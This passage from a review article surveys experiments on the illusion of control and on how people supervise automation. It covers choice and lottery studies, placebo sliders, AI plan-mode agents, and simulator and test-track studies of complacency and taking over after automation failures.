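| Dice lottery: how likely winning felt (1–9) | 5.49 | 5.45 |
| Dice lottery: bet out of $0.50 | $0.21 | $0.21 |
| Lottery with equal odds: bet out of $0.50 | $0.18 | $0.18 |
| Lottery with unequal odds: bet out of $0.50 | $0.25 | $0.20 |
| Chocolates without labels: expected satisfaction (1–9) | 6.37 | 6.19 |
| Chocolates with labels: expected satisfaction (1–9) | 7.84 | 6.04 |

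People given a choice behaved much like people without one, unless the choice helped them get something better.

In the next four experiments, a difference did appear. Participants chose or received one of several identical boxes, one of which contained a $1 prize, and estimated the chance that theirs was the winner. With three boxes, people who rated all of them gave their own box a 36.5% chance on average if they had chosen it and 30.4% if they had not. This difference in averages looks like Langer's illusion, although across the four experiments between 76% and 85% of participants said that their box was no more or less likely to win than chance would suggest.

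Klusowski and colleagues attribute the difference to beliefs that some people held before choosing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 25 people out of 100 think one of three boxes is lucky and give it a 50% chance of winning, leaving 25% for each of the others. The other 75 people give each box a one-in-three chance. If everyone chooses, the 25 believers all pick their lucky box, and the average estimate for one's own box is 0.75 × 33.3% + 0.25 × 50% = 37.5%. If the experimenter assigns boxes at random, the believers get their lucky box only a third of the time, and the average is 33.3%. The group that chose therefore appears more confident, even though choosing did not change anyone's beliefs.

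The last two experiments tested this by asking some people for their estimates before they chose or received a box. Although the researchers had told participants that the boxes had equal chances, 33% in one experiment and 26% in the other already favoured some boxes. Choosing did not raise people's estimates for their favourite box, as it should have if choosing creates an illusion. In the final experiment, the average estimate for the favourite box was 38.0% beforehand, 37.3% after choosing and 40.6% after receiving a box at random.

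*Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?* (Monson, James and colleagues, 2024) repeated this final experiment with 3,064 people. The share who gave the boxes unequal chances was 20.7% before choosing, 22.0% after choosing and 22.2% after receiving a box. The statistical analysis substantially supported the conclusion that choosing made no difference. Unequal estimates were much more common among people who scored high on a superstition scale with items such as "Horoscopes are right too often for it to be a coincidence".

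Klusowski and colleagues suggest that people in Langer's study who picked their own lottery card may have asked more for it because they liked the player on it or feared regretting the sale. Clark and Wohl accept that the act of choosing changes little, but they wonder whether the 17 experiments refute a straw man. They note that lottery players choose family birthdays because they already think those numbers are special, and that Langer treated choice as only one of several influences. This is a fair defence of her wider theory, since Klusowski and colleagues did not test competition, familiarity or active involvement. But it does not support the popular claim that simply giving people a choice makes them feel in control.

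### The investment-bank traders

*Trading on illusions* (Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues, 2003) studied 107 traders at investment banks in London, whose work requires them to tell skill from luck. The traders watched a moving line that resembled a share index and tried to raise it as high as possible with three computer keys. The researchers told them that the line moved partly at random and that the keys might have some effect, but the keys had none. The traders then rated how successful they had been, and the researchers treated higher ratings as a stronger illusion of control.

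Traders with a stronger illusion of control scored lower on analysis, risk management and contribution to profits, and they earned less. The illusion may have harmed their work, because a trader who believes he caused a lucky gain has less reason to limit his risks or question his method.

The correlation could also have other explanations. Traders with strong analytical skills may more easily notice that the keys do nothing and may also manage risk better, in which case the illusion itself does no harm. Or poor results may cause the illusion, if struggling traders want to believe that they are in control. To test whether the illusion harms trading, researchers would have to reduce it in a randomly chosen group of traders and see whether their trading improved. The measure is also imperfect, because a trader who saw the line rise might call the session a success without taking credit for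 it.

### What carries over to automation

None of these studies varied the capability of a machine. The nearest equivalent is Alloy and Abramson's second experiment, which varied how often a light came on while the student had no control over it. A more capable system also produces good results more often, whatever its operator does, so operators who judge their control by how often results are good will feel more in control as the system improves. But the students had no obvious other explanation for the light, whereas an operator knows that engineers built the machine to produce good results and may credit the machine.

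The tendency to give middling estimates also applies to operators, because they are often unsure how much they contribute. Suppose automation reduces an operator's influence from 85% to 15%. Under the invented rule above, her felt control would fall from 74.5% to 25.5%. She would notice most of the loss, but she would go from underestimating her control by 10.5 points to overestimating it by 10.5 points. A survey that found operators of advanced systems overestimating their control would therefore not show that automation had made them feel more powerful.

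The experiments on choice give less reason to expect an illusion. They suggest that an operator who knows that settings are equivalent will usually not feel that choosing between them improves the result. In real work, though, she may not know that the settings are equivalent, and she may have good reason to think they differ.

In the light experiments, gaps in which nothing happened could make a useless button seem effective. An operator's idle hours are usually ones in which the system runs well without her, so counting them should make her actions seem less effective. She also has months to learn what her actions do, while Klusowski's participants made a single choice and could not learn from experience. But an operator at a chemical plant cannot safely ignore half the alarms to find out whether her responses matter, whereas a student in a light experiment can stop pressing the button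 for 20 trials to see what happens.

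## Software experiments with working, trivial and fake controls

Software makes it easy to test controls that do little or nothing. A researcher can show two people the same screen, with a slider that works for only one of them, and ask both how much control they feel. Most of these experiments have measured felt control or satisfaction, and few have measured understanding. Some have also varied how much of the work the machine did, including experiments with a flight task, a tracking task and email.

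### A fake slider on a social media feed

In *The illusion of control: Placebo effects of control settings*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) gave people a Twitter feed with a slider that was supposed to select posts by popularity. For some viewers the slider worked, and for others it produced a random selection. Viewers were more satisfied when they had a slider, whether it worked or not, and the fake one raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. When the feed did not match their expectations, viewers often blamed themselves, even if the slider was random, which implies that they believed it worked.

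The experiment left open why the fake slider pleased people. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, a team that included Vaccaro, tested four explanations:

| Explanation | Prediction | Result in the main experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations | People who use a slider feel more in control, and so more satisfied, even if it is fake | Weak support |
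| Clicking | Clicking on anything that changes the feed raises satisfaction | Little or no effect |
| Sovereignty | Having a slider raises felt control and satisfaction, even in people who don't use it | No sign of it |
| Randomness | People enjoy a shuffled feed more than a chronological one | Little or no effect |

In the main experiment, 762 American adults each browsed one of five versions of a feed for 60 seconds. Two versions had no setting; one showed the posts in chronological order and the other shuffled them. The third had a working popularity slider, and the fourth had a fake one. The fifth had a button that only swapped the first two threads, to test whether clicking was enough to please people.

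The versions made very little difference to satisfaction. The largest gap, between the working slider and the shuffled feed without a setting, was about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. Hsu and colleagues estimated a 96% probability that this gap was under 0.45 points. The fake slider's average benefit was therefore far below the one point in the earlier study.

Felt control rose slightly among people who used the fake slider. Their estimated probability of feeling in control, meaning a score of at least 6 out of 8 on two questions, went from 8% to 12%, with a plausible range from practically no change to a doubling. Only 64 of the 226 people who had the fake slider used it, so a rise of four percentage points among them would add only about one point to the whole group's average. The comparison is also weaker than a fully random one because people chose whether to use the slider. Hsu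 and colleagues adjusted for how much people generally believe they determine what happens to them, but users may have differed from non-users in other ways.

The working slider raised felt control about as much as the fake one did, with estimated ratios of 1.3 and 1.5 respectively and plausible ranges that overlapped widely. Both effects were small, but their similarity is more relevant to the illusion of control. The two sliders gave people very different influence over the popularity of the posts, yet felt control did not clearly differ between them, even though each post displayed its number of likes.

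The fake slider did have one real effect, however. Each of its seven positions showed a different random seventh of the feed, so users who were bored with the current posts could move it to get new ones. In the 2018 study, the feed showed only ten posts at a time, and moving the slider was a way to see more. Hsu and colleagues suggest that this benefit may explain why the earlier effect was so much larger. If so, some of the satisfaction that looked like a placebo effect came from a control that was useful but mislabeled.

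Hsu and colleagues ran follow-up experiments and analysed 123 Twitter users who browsed their own feeds. Satisfaction again barely changed. This time, people who had a slider but left it alone tended to feel more in control than people without one, yet they were no more satisfied. Hsu and colleagues suspect that people who used the slider understood the question about control differently from people who didn't. Someone who hasn't touched the slider may agree with "I felt in control" because she could have changed the feed, while someone who has used it may agree because she thinks she did change it. Similarly, an operator who has never pressed her stop button could say she felt in control because she could have stopped the system, and she would be right as long as the button works.

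People can also overrate software that offers them no control. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, told some participants that an AI would adapt the difficulty of word puzzles to them, for instance by watching them through their webcam. No such AI existed, and everyone solved puzzles of the same difficulty. In the first experiment, with 369 people, those who believed in the AI expected to do better. In the second, with 100 people, they also rated their performance higher afterwards. Neither experiment found a significant effect on the error rate. The participants overrated the machine's help, which does not necessarily mean that they overrated their own influence.

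### Small adjustments and ignored feedback

A control can also work but have little effect. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey studied this case in experiments that let people slightly adjust an algorithm's forecasts. People often stop using an algorithm after noticing its flaws, even when it would still improve their results. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) write in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* that research has shown even minimal control can reduce this aversion.

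As an invented example, suppose an algorithm forecasts a student's exam score as 70 and lets the user change the forecast by at most 2 points. If this option persuades the user to rely on the algorithm, its appeal is out of proportion to its effect, but she isn't necessarily under an illusion. She may know that 2 points is very little and still like being able to correct a small mistake. To find out, a researcher would have to ask her how much of the final forecast she thinks she determined. The option may also benefit her if she would otherwise reject an algorithm that forecasts better than she does.

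Honeycutt and colleagues describe another experiment, with a program that recommends academic papers to cite. Users who could adjust how the program weighted different factors judged the same recommendations more relevant, and tended to accept recommendations immediately after making an adjustment.

Their own three experiments, published in July 2026, tested what happens when people give feedback to a system that ignores it. In the first, 107 people reviewed three rounds of 30 images in which a supposed AI had drawn boxes around human faces. Some only marked each image as right or wrong, while others also deleted and redrew the boxes. The researchers told half the groups that the system would learn from their feedback between rounds, and made them wait 45 seconds each time while it supposedly updated. The researchers had prepared all the answers in advance, with 80% correct in every round.

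At the end, participants who had heard that the system was learning rated their agreement with the statement "The system correctly uses my feedback". Their average was 4.71 on a seven-point scale, slightly above neutral, although their feedback had changed nothing. This is the closest the experiments came to measuring how much control participants felt, and it shows a mild illusion. However, the rating mostly reflects participants' belief in what the researchers had told them, which is different from misjudging the evidence of their own actions, as Langer's lottery players may have done.

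Participants were no more positive about the system when they thought it was learning from them. On average, they thought its accuracy fell from the first round to the third. Those who had redrawn boxes were more likely to think it had got worse, perhaps because correcting an error makes it easier to remember. The paper's abstract also reports that giving feedback reduced trust and perceived accuracy, but neither difference was statistically significant in this experiment. An earlier study by the same team had found both reductions.

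The second and third experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and listed the five words that had contributed most to each decision. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the program's decisions, and some also chose better words. Accuracy again stayed at 80%, but this time people in every group thought it improved from the first round to the last. Since people who gave no feedback also thought accuracy improved, giving feedback can't have caused that impression. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people gradually came to accept the program's reasoning.

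Participants failed a simple test of understanding, which was to judge whether a system was getting better. They missed real improvement and also saw improvement where there was none. Imagined improvement could also support an illusion of control, since someone who thinks that her corrections are training the system has a reason to take credit for it. The researchers did not ask whether any participants took credit.

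### Planning with a spreadsheet agent

In most of these experiments the researchers deceived people about a control, but *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) tested a working one in Microsoft Excel. The researchers built a spreadsheet version of *plan mode*, a feature of many AI agents for programmers in which the agent proposes a plan and waits for approval before doing anything. Their agent first asks clarifying questions, then displays a plan of up to seven steps. The user can add, delete, reorder or rewrite steps, or tell the agent to carry out only the first few.

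Twenty-four people used Plan Mode for one task and an ordinary agent, called Act Mode, for another. Act Mode starts editing the spreadsheet as soon as the user makes a request. Both modes used the same AI model, so the study varied the controls but not the system's underlying capability. Half the tasks were to create a budget or a schedule, and the other half were to choose a holiday or a film from a large table.

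Only 2 of the 24 people edited the plan in the interface, and 6 used the button for carrying out part of it. Yet 14 praised the ability to edit or rearrange the steps as a way to control or steer the agent. When people compared the two modes directly, they generally preferred Plan Mode on questions about communicating with the agent and steering it towards their goals. The results of the work hardly differed:

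| | Plan Mode | Act Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of features in a budget | 9 | 10.5 |
| Median number of features in a schedule | 3 | 4.5 |
| Median number of data columns used to choose a holiday or film | 4.5 | 5 |
| People who felt creatively responsible for the spreadsheet | 16 of 24 | 14 of 24 |
| People who said it was what they were aiming for | 19 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| People who were very satisfied with it | 22 of 24 | 23 of 24 |

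Act Mode spread its budgets over more tables, with a median of 10.5 against 4.5, but the tables contained only slightly more kinds of information.

The plan gave people real control, not just a feeling of it. The agent was supposed to follow the plan, so deleting a step would have changed what it did. People had this control even when they didn't use it, just as a driver who hasn't braked for an hour can still stop.

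People also influenced the work in ways that a count of edits doesn't include. They answered 88 of the agent's 99 clarifying questions, and those answers contained 44% of the requirements they expressed in Plan Mode. Ten people changed the first plan, usually by asking in the chat. Because people had said more beforehand, they spent fewer turns asking for changes to the finished spreadsheet, an average of 1.4 compared with 2.2 in Act Mode.

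The spreadsheet comparison also has limits. Kumar and colleagues counted features such as types of expense, but two budgets can have the same features when only one suits the household. There were fewer later changes with Plan Mode, as one would expect if it produced a better fit. But participants were about equally likely in both modes to say that the spreadsheet was what they had been aiming for. Since nearly everyone was satisfied with both, the short tasks may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

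Kumar and colleagues consider a less flattering explanation for the similar results. The agent may have asked about things users would have mentioned anyway, or that Act Mode would have included without being asked. They add that automation bias may have contributed, since people answered most of the questions and often accepted the plan unchanged. By choosing the questions, the agent also influenced which parts of the task people thought about, a mild form of the agenda control that Moon and Boudreaux describe.

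The evidence that people felt more in control in Plan Mode is also uncertain. The researcher demonstrated Plan Mode's special features to participants, but gave no similar demonstration for Act Mode, and then listened as they thought aloud. Some may have praised the features out of politeness or because the demonstration had drawn attention to them. When participants rated each mode separately, they reported nearly the same feeling of creative responsibility in both.

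Kumar and colleagues regard "control without action" as valuable in itself, and cite a 2024 study of data analysis in which tools for steering an AI also made people feel more in control without improving their performance. Whether people feel more control than they have depends on how much their answers change the result. A researcher could measure this by having the agent build one spreadsheet from a user's own answers and another from a stranger's, then asking the user to pick the better one without knowing which was which. If users chose their own only half the time, their answers would have had no influence they could recognise.

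### Visible automation and lower felt control

Other experiments have found that people feel less in control when a machine takes over more of the work. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, asked 13 people with no particular flying expertise to supervise a simulated aircraft. When another aircraft appeared on its path, somebody or something had to choose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and press a button to engage it. The researchers automated these steps one after another:

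| Level of automation | Chooses the heading | Sets the heading | Engages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Person | Person | Person |
| Second | Machine | Person | Person |
| Third | Machine | Machine | Person |
| Full | Machine | Machine | Machine |

After each block of nine trials, participants rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. Their ratings fell with every step that the machine took over.

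Berberian and colleagues also used an indirect measure of the sense of agency called *intentional binding*. People tend to judge the time between a voluntary action and its effect to be shorter than the same interval after an involuntary movement. Participants estimated the delay between engaging the heading and seeing a message saying whether the conflict was resolved. The true delay was 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds. The more steps the machine took, the longer people thought the delay was, except at the shortest delay, where the level of automation made no significant difference. Within participants, the two measures had a strong negative correlation, averaging −0.84.

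This result counts directly against the claim that people still feel in control when a system is automated. At higher levels of automation, people contributed less and felt less in control. But the study made control easier to judge accurately, because people tried all four levels in one session and could tell which steps they had performed by hand. An operator who has only used a highly automated system lacks that comparison. The study also had very few participants, and each rated each level only once.

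The third level is the most relevant to people who approve the work of AI agents. The machine chose and set the heading, but nothing happened unless the person pressed a button. People felt less responsible for the manoeuvre than when they had set the heading themselves, but more than when they just watched. That ordering seems reasonable, since their press was necessary but they had no part in choosing the heading.

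Felt control may have fallen partly because people no longer made the decision. The review *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes an experiment in which people's sense of agency was strongest when they could choose from many actions and weakest when they had only one. This is compatible with the finding that choice alone didn't make lottery players more confident, because people can feel that they caused an event without expecting it to turn out well.

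*Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (Miura, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2025) found a similar loss of felt control with a modern AI system. In the study, 12 Japanese participants answered formal emails in three ways. They wrote some replies unaided and had an AI draft others from instructions they typed. For the rest, the AI read the incoming email and asked multiple-choice questions, such as whether they would accept a role on a committee, then wrote a reply based on their answers. Participants could edit every draft before sending it.

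Answering questions was the most efficient method, and independent readers rated the resulting emails higher than the unaided ones. Participants also said it made the sender's requests easier to understand. But they noticed that they were doing less, and they felt less like the author of the reply and less in control of its content than with either of the other methods.

Miura and colleagues then let people use the system for their own email for five days. They analysed the experience of eight people, three of whom reported a weaker sense of agency and control. One described changing from an author to an editor, and another compared the process to an assembly line. The other five reported no change, and gave reasons such as checking the content carefully, replacing words they would not normally use, or dealing with matters that concerned them closely. The sample is small, and the study did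 not measure how much people's edits improved the emails. Still, the comments suggest that people judge their control partly by how much they have done.

This seems to contradict the spreadsheet study, in which people also answered an AI's questions. The results may differ because people compared answering questions with different alternatives. For the spreadsheet users, the alternative was an agent that began work immediately, so questions gave them more say at the start. For the email users, the alternatives were writing their own words or instructions, so choosing from prepared answers gave them less say. How much control people feel over an AI system may therefore depend on what they used before, as well as on what the system allows them to do.

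### Hidden assistance

Felt control can rise with automation when people keep acting and the machine quietly improves what they do. Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, had people use a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar. The computer reduced their errors by a certain percentage without telling them. On the screen, the cursor's distance from the centre followed this rule:

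displayed error = (1 − degree of automation) × the person's own error

If a person's own movement would have left the cursor 100 pixels from the centre, she saw it 67 pixels away with 33% automation and 10 pixels away with 90%. At 100%, the cursor followed the centre perfectly and the joystick had no effect. In some trials, the computer made the errors larger instead. After each trial of about 17 seconds, people rated from 1 to 7 how much they had controlled the cursor and how well they had performed.

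In the first experiment, with 30 people, felt control was higher with 33% automation than with none, stayed about the same at 66%, and fell below the unaided level at 100%. People's ratings of their own performance kept rising as automation increased. In a second experiment, Ueda and colleagues tested automation between 80% and 100% with another 30 people and report that felt control began to decline only above 90%.

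Among these experiments, this is the clearest case of people feeling more in control as automation reduces their influence. At 90% automation, correcting a 100-pixel error moves the displayed cursor only 10 pixels closer to the centre, so the person has a tenth of her normal influence over accuracy, yet she doesn't feel less in control. The decline in felt control at full automation shows that people could still tell having very little influence from having none.

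Without these people's input, the cursor would still have gone where they wanted at full automation, and nearly as well at 90%, so their success was becoming what Chin and colleagues call a foregone conclusion. This weakens the objection that they were right to feel in control because assistance made the cursor go where they wanted more reliably.

Ueda and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Wen and colleagues, in which people pressed keys to move a dot into a square and a computer prevented the dot from moving away from it. People felt more in control with this assistance than without it, even when the researchers told them about it, so secrecy doesn't seem to be essential. In another experiment, which used a virtual hand, people felt less in control when the computer's changes made their performance worse. Good results therefore seem to affect how much control people feel, as they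 did in the experiments with buttons and lights.

In the flight task, the machine took over whole steps and left people with less to do. In the tracking task, people were equally busy at every level of automation because they had to keep moving the joystick or the cursor would disappear. People who are continuously active and see good results may have trouble noticing that the machine is producing most of them. This could apply to a driver whose car gently corrects her steering, or to a writer whose software improves each sentence as she types. It applies less well to someone who waits for an AI agent to finish a two-hour job.

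Ueda and colleagues suggest that letting operators contribute a little may be enough to preserve their sense of agency while keeping nearly all the benefit of automation. They see this as a way to keep operators involved, because some researchers think that losing the sense of agency contributes to poor performance when automation fails. The experiment showed that people with a small contribution still felt in control, but it included no automation failures, so it did not test whether they would have noticed a fault or been ready to take over.

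## Simulator experiments on noticing failures and taking over

Since about 1980, researchers have used simulators to study how people respond when automation fails. Participants usually learn a task, then do it with automation that works well long enough for them to get used to it. The automation then breaks down or gives wrong advice without warning. Researchers record whether participants notice, how long they take to recover, and how well they do the task by hand. Many also measure situation awareness.

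These experiments cover understanding and influence, two of the three parts of the claim about automation. Situation awareness is part of understanding, and recovery after a failure shows influence because the result then depends on what the person does. Many experiments also compare several degrees of automation, but researchers have rarely asked participants how much control they feel.

### A simulated space capsule

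Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had 56 engineering students supervise the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. The system automatically kept oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits, but any of nine faults, such as a leaking valve or a defective sensor, could push a reading out of range. The student then had to identify the cause, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand during the 60-second repair.

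Some students worked without help, and the others had one of three aids. The simplest gave a diagnosis. Another added a list of actions for the student to carry out. The most automated aid gave a diagnosis and a plan, then carried out the actions itself once the student confirmed the plan.

Students could check most diagnoses by opening two to four readings on the screen. The researchers knew which readings students needed to check for each fault, so they could tell exactly which ones a student had skipped. This gave them a standard for judging complacency, and such a standard is hard to find in most real jobs.

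While the aids worked, students who had one performed better and reported less workload than students without one, and the benefit depended on how much the aid did. When the aid failed and students had to work by hand again, those who had used the most automated version had difficulties. But the degree of automation made no difference to complacency or automation bias. Students with the simplest aid were also prone to accept a diagnosis without checking it properly.

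Manzey and colleagues cite two earlier studies of this task in which 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Most of those who did had not opened all the readings they needed, and people who had never seen the aid fail were especially likely to skip checks. A minority made the error even after checking everything. A second experiment by Manzey and colleagues suggested that some people make this error because they see that a reading contradicts the aid but decide to believe the aid anyway, while others look at the reading without taking it in.

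### Two founding experiments

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found early evidence of complacency in 1993. They gave some participants automation with constant reliability and others automation whose reliability varied over time. After about 20 minutes, the participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing failures. But when monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, and varying the reliability made no difference.

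So the participants could monitor the machine, but did so poorly when they had other work to do. Paying less attention to the machine may be reasonable if it has been behaving consistently. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that both experts and novices become complacent, and that simple practice does not prevent it.

The 1993 result only partly supports Endsley's automation conundrum, which holds that operators become less able to take over as automation becomes more reliable. Parasuraman and colleagues showed that operators monitor automation less well when its reliability is steady than when it changes. That finding doesn't show what would happen if engineers raised a steady reliability from 90% to 99%.

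Endsley herself, with Kiris, tested the other half of the conundrum in 1995 by varying how much of a navigation task the automation did. A later meta-analysis summarised their results with Kendall's tau (τ), a correlation between two rankings. It is +1 if a measure rises with every increase in automation, −1 if it falls every time, and 0 if there is no overall trend. Five degrees of automation can be paired in ten ways. A value of −0.84, which Endsley and Kiris's results produced, means that people did significantly worse with the more automated version in seven pairs and that the other three were tied:

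τ = (pairs that rise − pairs that fall) / √(all pairs × untied pairs) = (0 − 7) / √(10 × 7) = −0.84

Situation awareness and performance after the failure both had this value, while workload showed no trend. The calculation measures how consistently people did worse with more automation, but not how much worse they did. Endsley and Kiris favoured intermediate levels of automation, which keep people at least partly involved.

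### The lumberjack effect

Linda Onnasch led the meta-analysis, which combined 18 experiments and appeared in 2014. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later summarised its conclusion by comparing automation to a tree, which falls harder the taller it is. On this view, more automation improves results and reduces workload while it works, but its failures do more damage.

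To compare experiments on different tasks, the team ranked the versions of automation within each one. Working by hand had rank 0. A version ranked higher than another if it did a larger share of the same stage of the work or also took on a later stage. The stages were gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The three space-capsule aids therefore had ranks 1, 2 and 3. The team ranked the results too, counting two versions as tied unless they differed significantly. They then calculated τ for each experiment and averaged the values:

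| Measure | Experiments | Average τ as automation increased |
|---|---|---|
| Main task while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Main task by hand after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Other tasks while the automation worked | 8 | +0.29 |
| Other tasks after a breakdown | 3 | 0 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit to routine work is well established, but the evidence for the two drawbacks is weaker. The team used one-sided tests, which detect a change only in the predicted direction, and obtained p-values of 0.031 for performance after a breakdown and 0.049 for situation awareness. Two-sided tests would roughly double both p-values, putting them above the usual 5% threshold. However, the team also treated every non-significant difference as a tie, which may have hidden some real effects.

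The measure of situation awareness also covered more than awareness. It included direct questions about the task, as well as errors such as following wrong advice or missing a problem when no alarm sounded. Those errors can indicate that someone has lost track of events, but a person who knows the readings may also follow wrong advice because she trusts the machine more.

Some experiments don't fit the pattern. Of the 11 that measured situation awareness, five found that it fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it rose. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues in which people recovered better after a breakdown if their aid had carried out its plan unless they vetoed it. These participants spent more time checking the aid's diagnoses. However, they had only a fixed time to veto the plan, so the conditions differed in time pressure as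 well as automation.

Six experiments in the meta-analysis compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also chose actions. Average τ was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The team therefore recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever they might have to take over. But only two of the six experiments tested performance after a breakdown, and both came from Manzey's group in Berlin. It is plausible that choosing actions keeps people prepared, but −0.90 is a very uncertain estimate of how strong the effect is.

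The team found no sign that better displays of what the automation is doing reduced these drawbacks, but they warned that they had too few experiments to rule out a benefit.

### Nuclear operators and students

Most participants in these experiments were students who had learned an unfamiliar task a few hours earlier. *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) argued that such results may not apply to complex workplaces. Only four of the 18 experiments used other participants, with mixed results. Military staff routing simulated drones did worse with more automation, even when the automation was working. Other military personnel and air traffic controllers showed no effect on any measure. Airline pilots did better with more automation, but their entry in the table covers only routine performance.

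Jamieson and Skraaning also doubted that automation in complex systems can be ranked at all. They quoted a US aviation working group which found that several airlines had introduced fixed levels of cockpit automation and then abandoned them. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in different combinations, and these don't fall into a single order from less to more automation.

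They then reported their own results from licensed nuclear plant operators working in a realistic simulator of a complete control room. A computerised system helped the operators carry out test procedures at four degrees of automation, including doing them by hand. Increasing the automation did not affect performance or workload, and situation awareness improved considerably. In a full article in 2019, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that their results did not support the lumberjack effect and that the effect was of little use to designers of complex systems.

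In 2020 Wickens and colleagues replied that this had not been a proper test of the lumberjack effect, because the automation never failed. A valve in the plant's pressure relief system failed, while the computerised procedures kept working. It would be unsurprising if operators with more help from a working system dealt with a faulty valve just as well, or better. A proper test would have needed the procedure system itself to break down or suggest a wrong step.

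They had other objections:

- The study had no measure of routine performance, so it could not show the trade-off that the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledged this in 2019, although their 2018 table lists the lack of an effect under routine performance.
- The measure of situation awareness asked operators which plant readings were important at that moment. Someone may know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
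- With eight crews in each condition, the study may have been too small to detect a difference in performance.
- The operators' own ratings did follow the lumberjack pattern. Asked about problems of being out of the loop, they gave answers that became less favourable as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance had not changed.

The objection about the valve is convincing, so the study can't refute the lumberjack effect. The study is still relevant to supervisors, because operators often use automation to deal with faults in something else, and more automation did not make them noticeably worse at this in the study. Even if the measure of awareness was too narrow, the results are some evidence that more automation can help operators understand what matters.

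Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how well the lumberjack effect applies to complex workplaces. The 2018 table leaves out some evidence from professionals. Manzey and colleagues describe how the airline pilots in the same experiment responded to wrong advice while dealing with ice on the wings or tail. One aid told them where the ice was, and the other also recommended a response. Accurate aids improved the pilots' decisions, but with inaccurate aids they did worse than with no aid, especially if the aid recommended a response. Pilots followed the advice even when the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The meta-analysis left this result out of that column because it counted performance after a failure only if the automation had stopped working and people had to take over by hand.

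### Drivers who expected the car to act

The space-capsule experiments suggest that people may look at a problem and still leave it to the machine. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested this with 106 Volvo employees on a test track. The drivers supervised a car that steered itself and kept its distance from a lead car, mostly at 70 km/h. After the automation had driven almost faultlessly for half an hour, the lead car swerved around an object in the lane. The drivers could have glimpsed the object 14 seconds before reaching it, but then the lead car hid it until about three seconds before impact.

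The first 30 drivers were told that the car could drive itself the whole way, but that they should supervise it and could override it. More than a third looked away from the road for over 8 seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the object appeared. The car braked automatically for this group. Only six drivers steered, and only one of them started before the car braked.

The other 76 drivers had cars that did not brake, and they also received much better warnings. In the second experiment, the drivers read a two-page manual about the car's limits and their responsibility for safety. In the third, they attended a 30-minute training session, usually days before the drive. The instructors explained that the car did not detect objects in the road, and showed a video in which the driver had to brake or steer to avoid one. All 76 received reminders if they looked away too much, and half of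 those in the third experiment also received reminders to keep their hands on the wheel.

| Information beforehand | Reminders | Object | Drivers who hit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Eyes on the road | Filled rubbish bag | 5 of 16 |
| Training session | Eyes on the road | Filled rubbish bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training session | Eyes on the road | Inflatable car | 3 of 15 |
| Training session | Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel | Filled rubbish bag | 4 of 15 |
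| Training session | Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel | Inflatable car | 5 of 15 |

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object, with no significant difference between the groups. The reminders got drivers to watch the road more and keep their hands on the wheel. Yet seven of the nine drivers who crashed despite the reminders about their hands were holding the wheel in the seconds before impact.

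The drivers' explanations suggest that many had wrongly predicted what the car would do. One who hit the rubbish bag had nearly steered, but "thought the car would steer away from the bag". Of the 16 drivers who crashed after the training session, 11 said they realised too late that they had to act. Several mentioned how well the car had driven up to then, and one pointed out that it had always braked for the car in front. It was natural to infer that it would also brake for an obstacle. Their instructors had told them otherwise during half an hour of training, but the half hour of smooth driving seems to have influenced them more.

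Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car's ability to handle the situation at 6.2 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the object. They gave these ratings after the event, so some may have used trust to explain why they had done nothing. Misplaced trust was probably not the only cause. In the last five seconds, 38% of the drivers who crashed after training glanced away from the road, compared with 7% of those who didn't crash. Others had looked towards the object when it first came into view but said they had not noticed it.

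Victor and colleagues acknowledge that people may behave differently on an empty test track with researchers in the car. Some drivers who crashed said they had assumed the test was safe. Nobody drove the same route by hand, so the 28% can't be compared with a crash rate for ordinary driving. Because the automation had the same capability throughout, the experiment also does not show whether a less capable car would have kept drivers better prepared.

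### Partial automation compared with manual driving

*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a 2026 simulator study, did include manual driving. In Level 2 driving, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. Drivers using this automation began to respond to hazards significantly later, and left smaller safety margins, than in manual driving. They did not consistently take longer to look at the hazards, so here too the delay seems to have occurred largely between seeing a hazard and acting on it.

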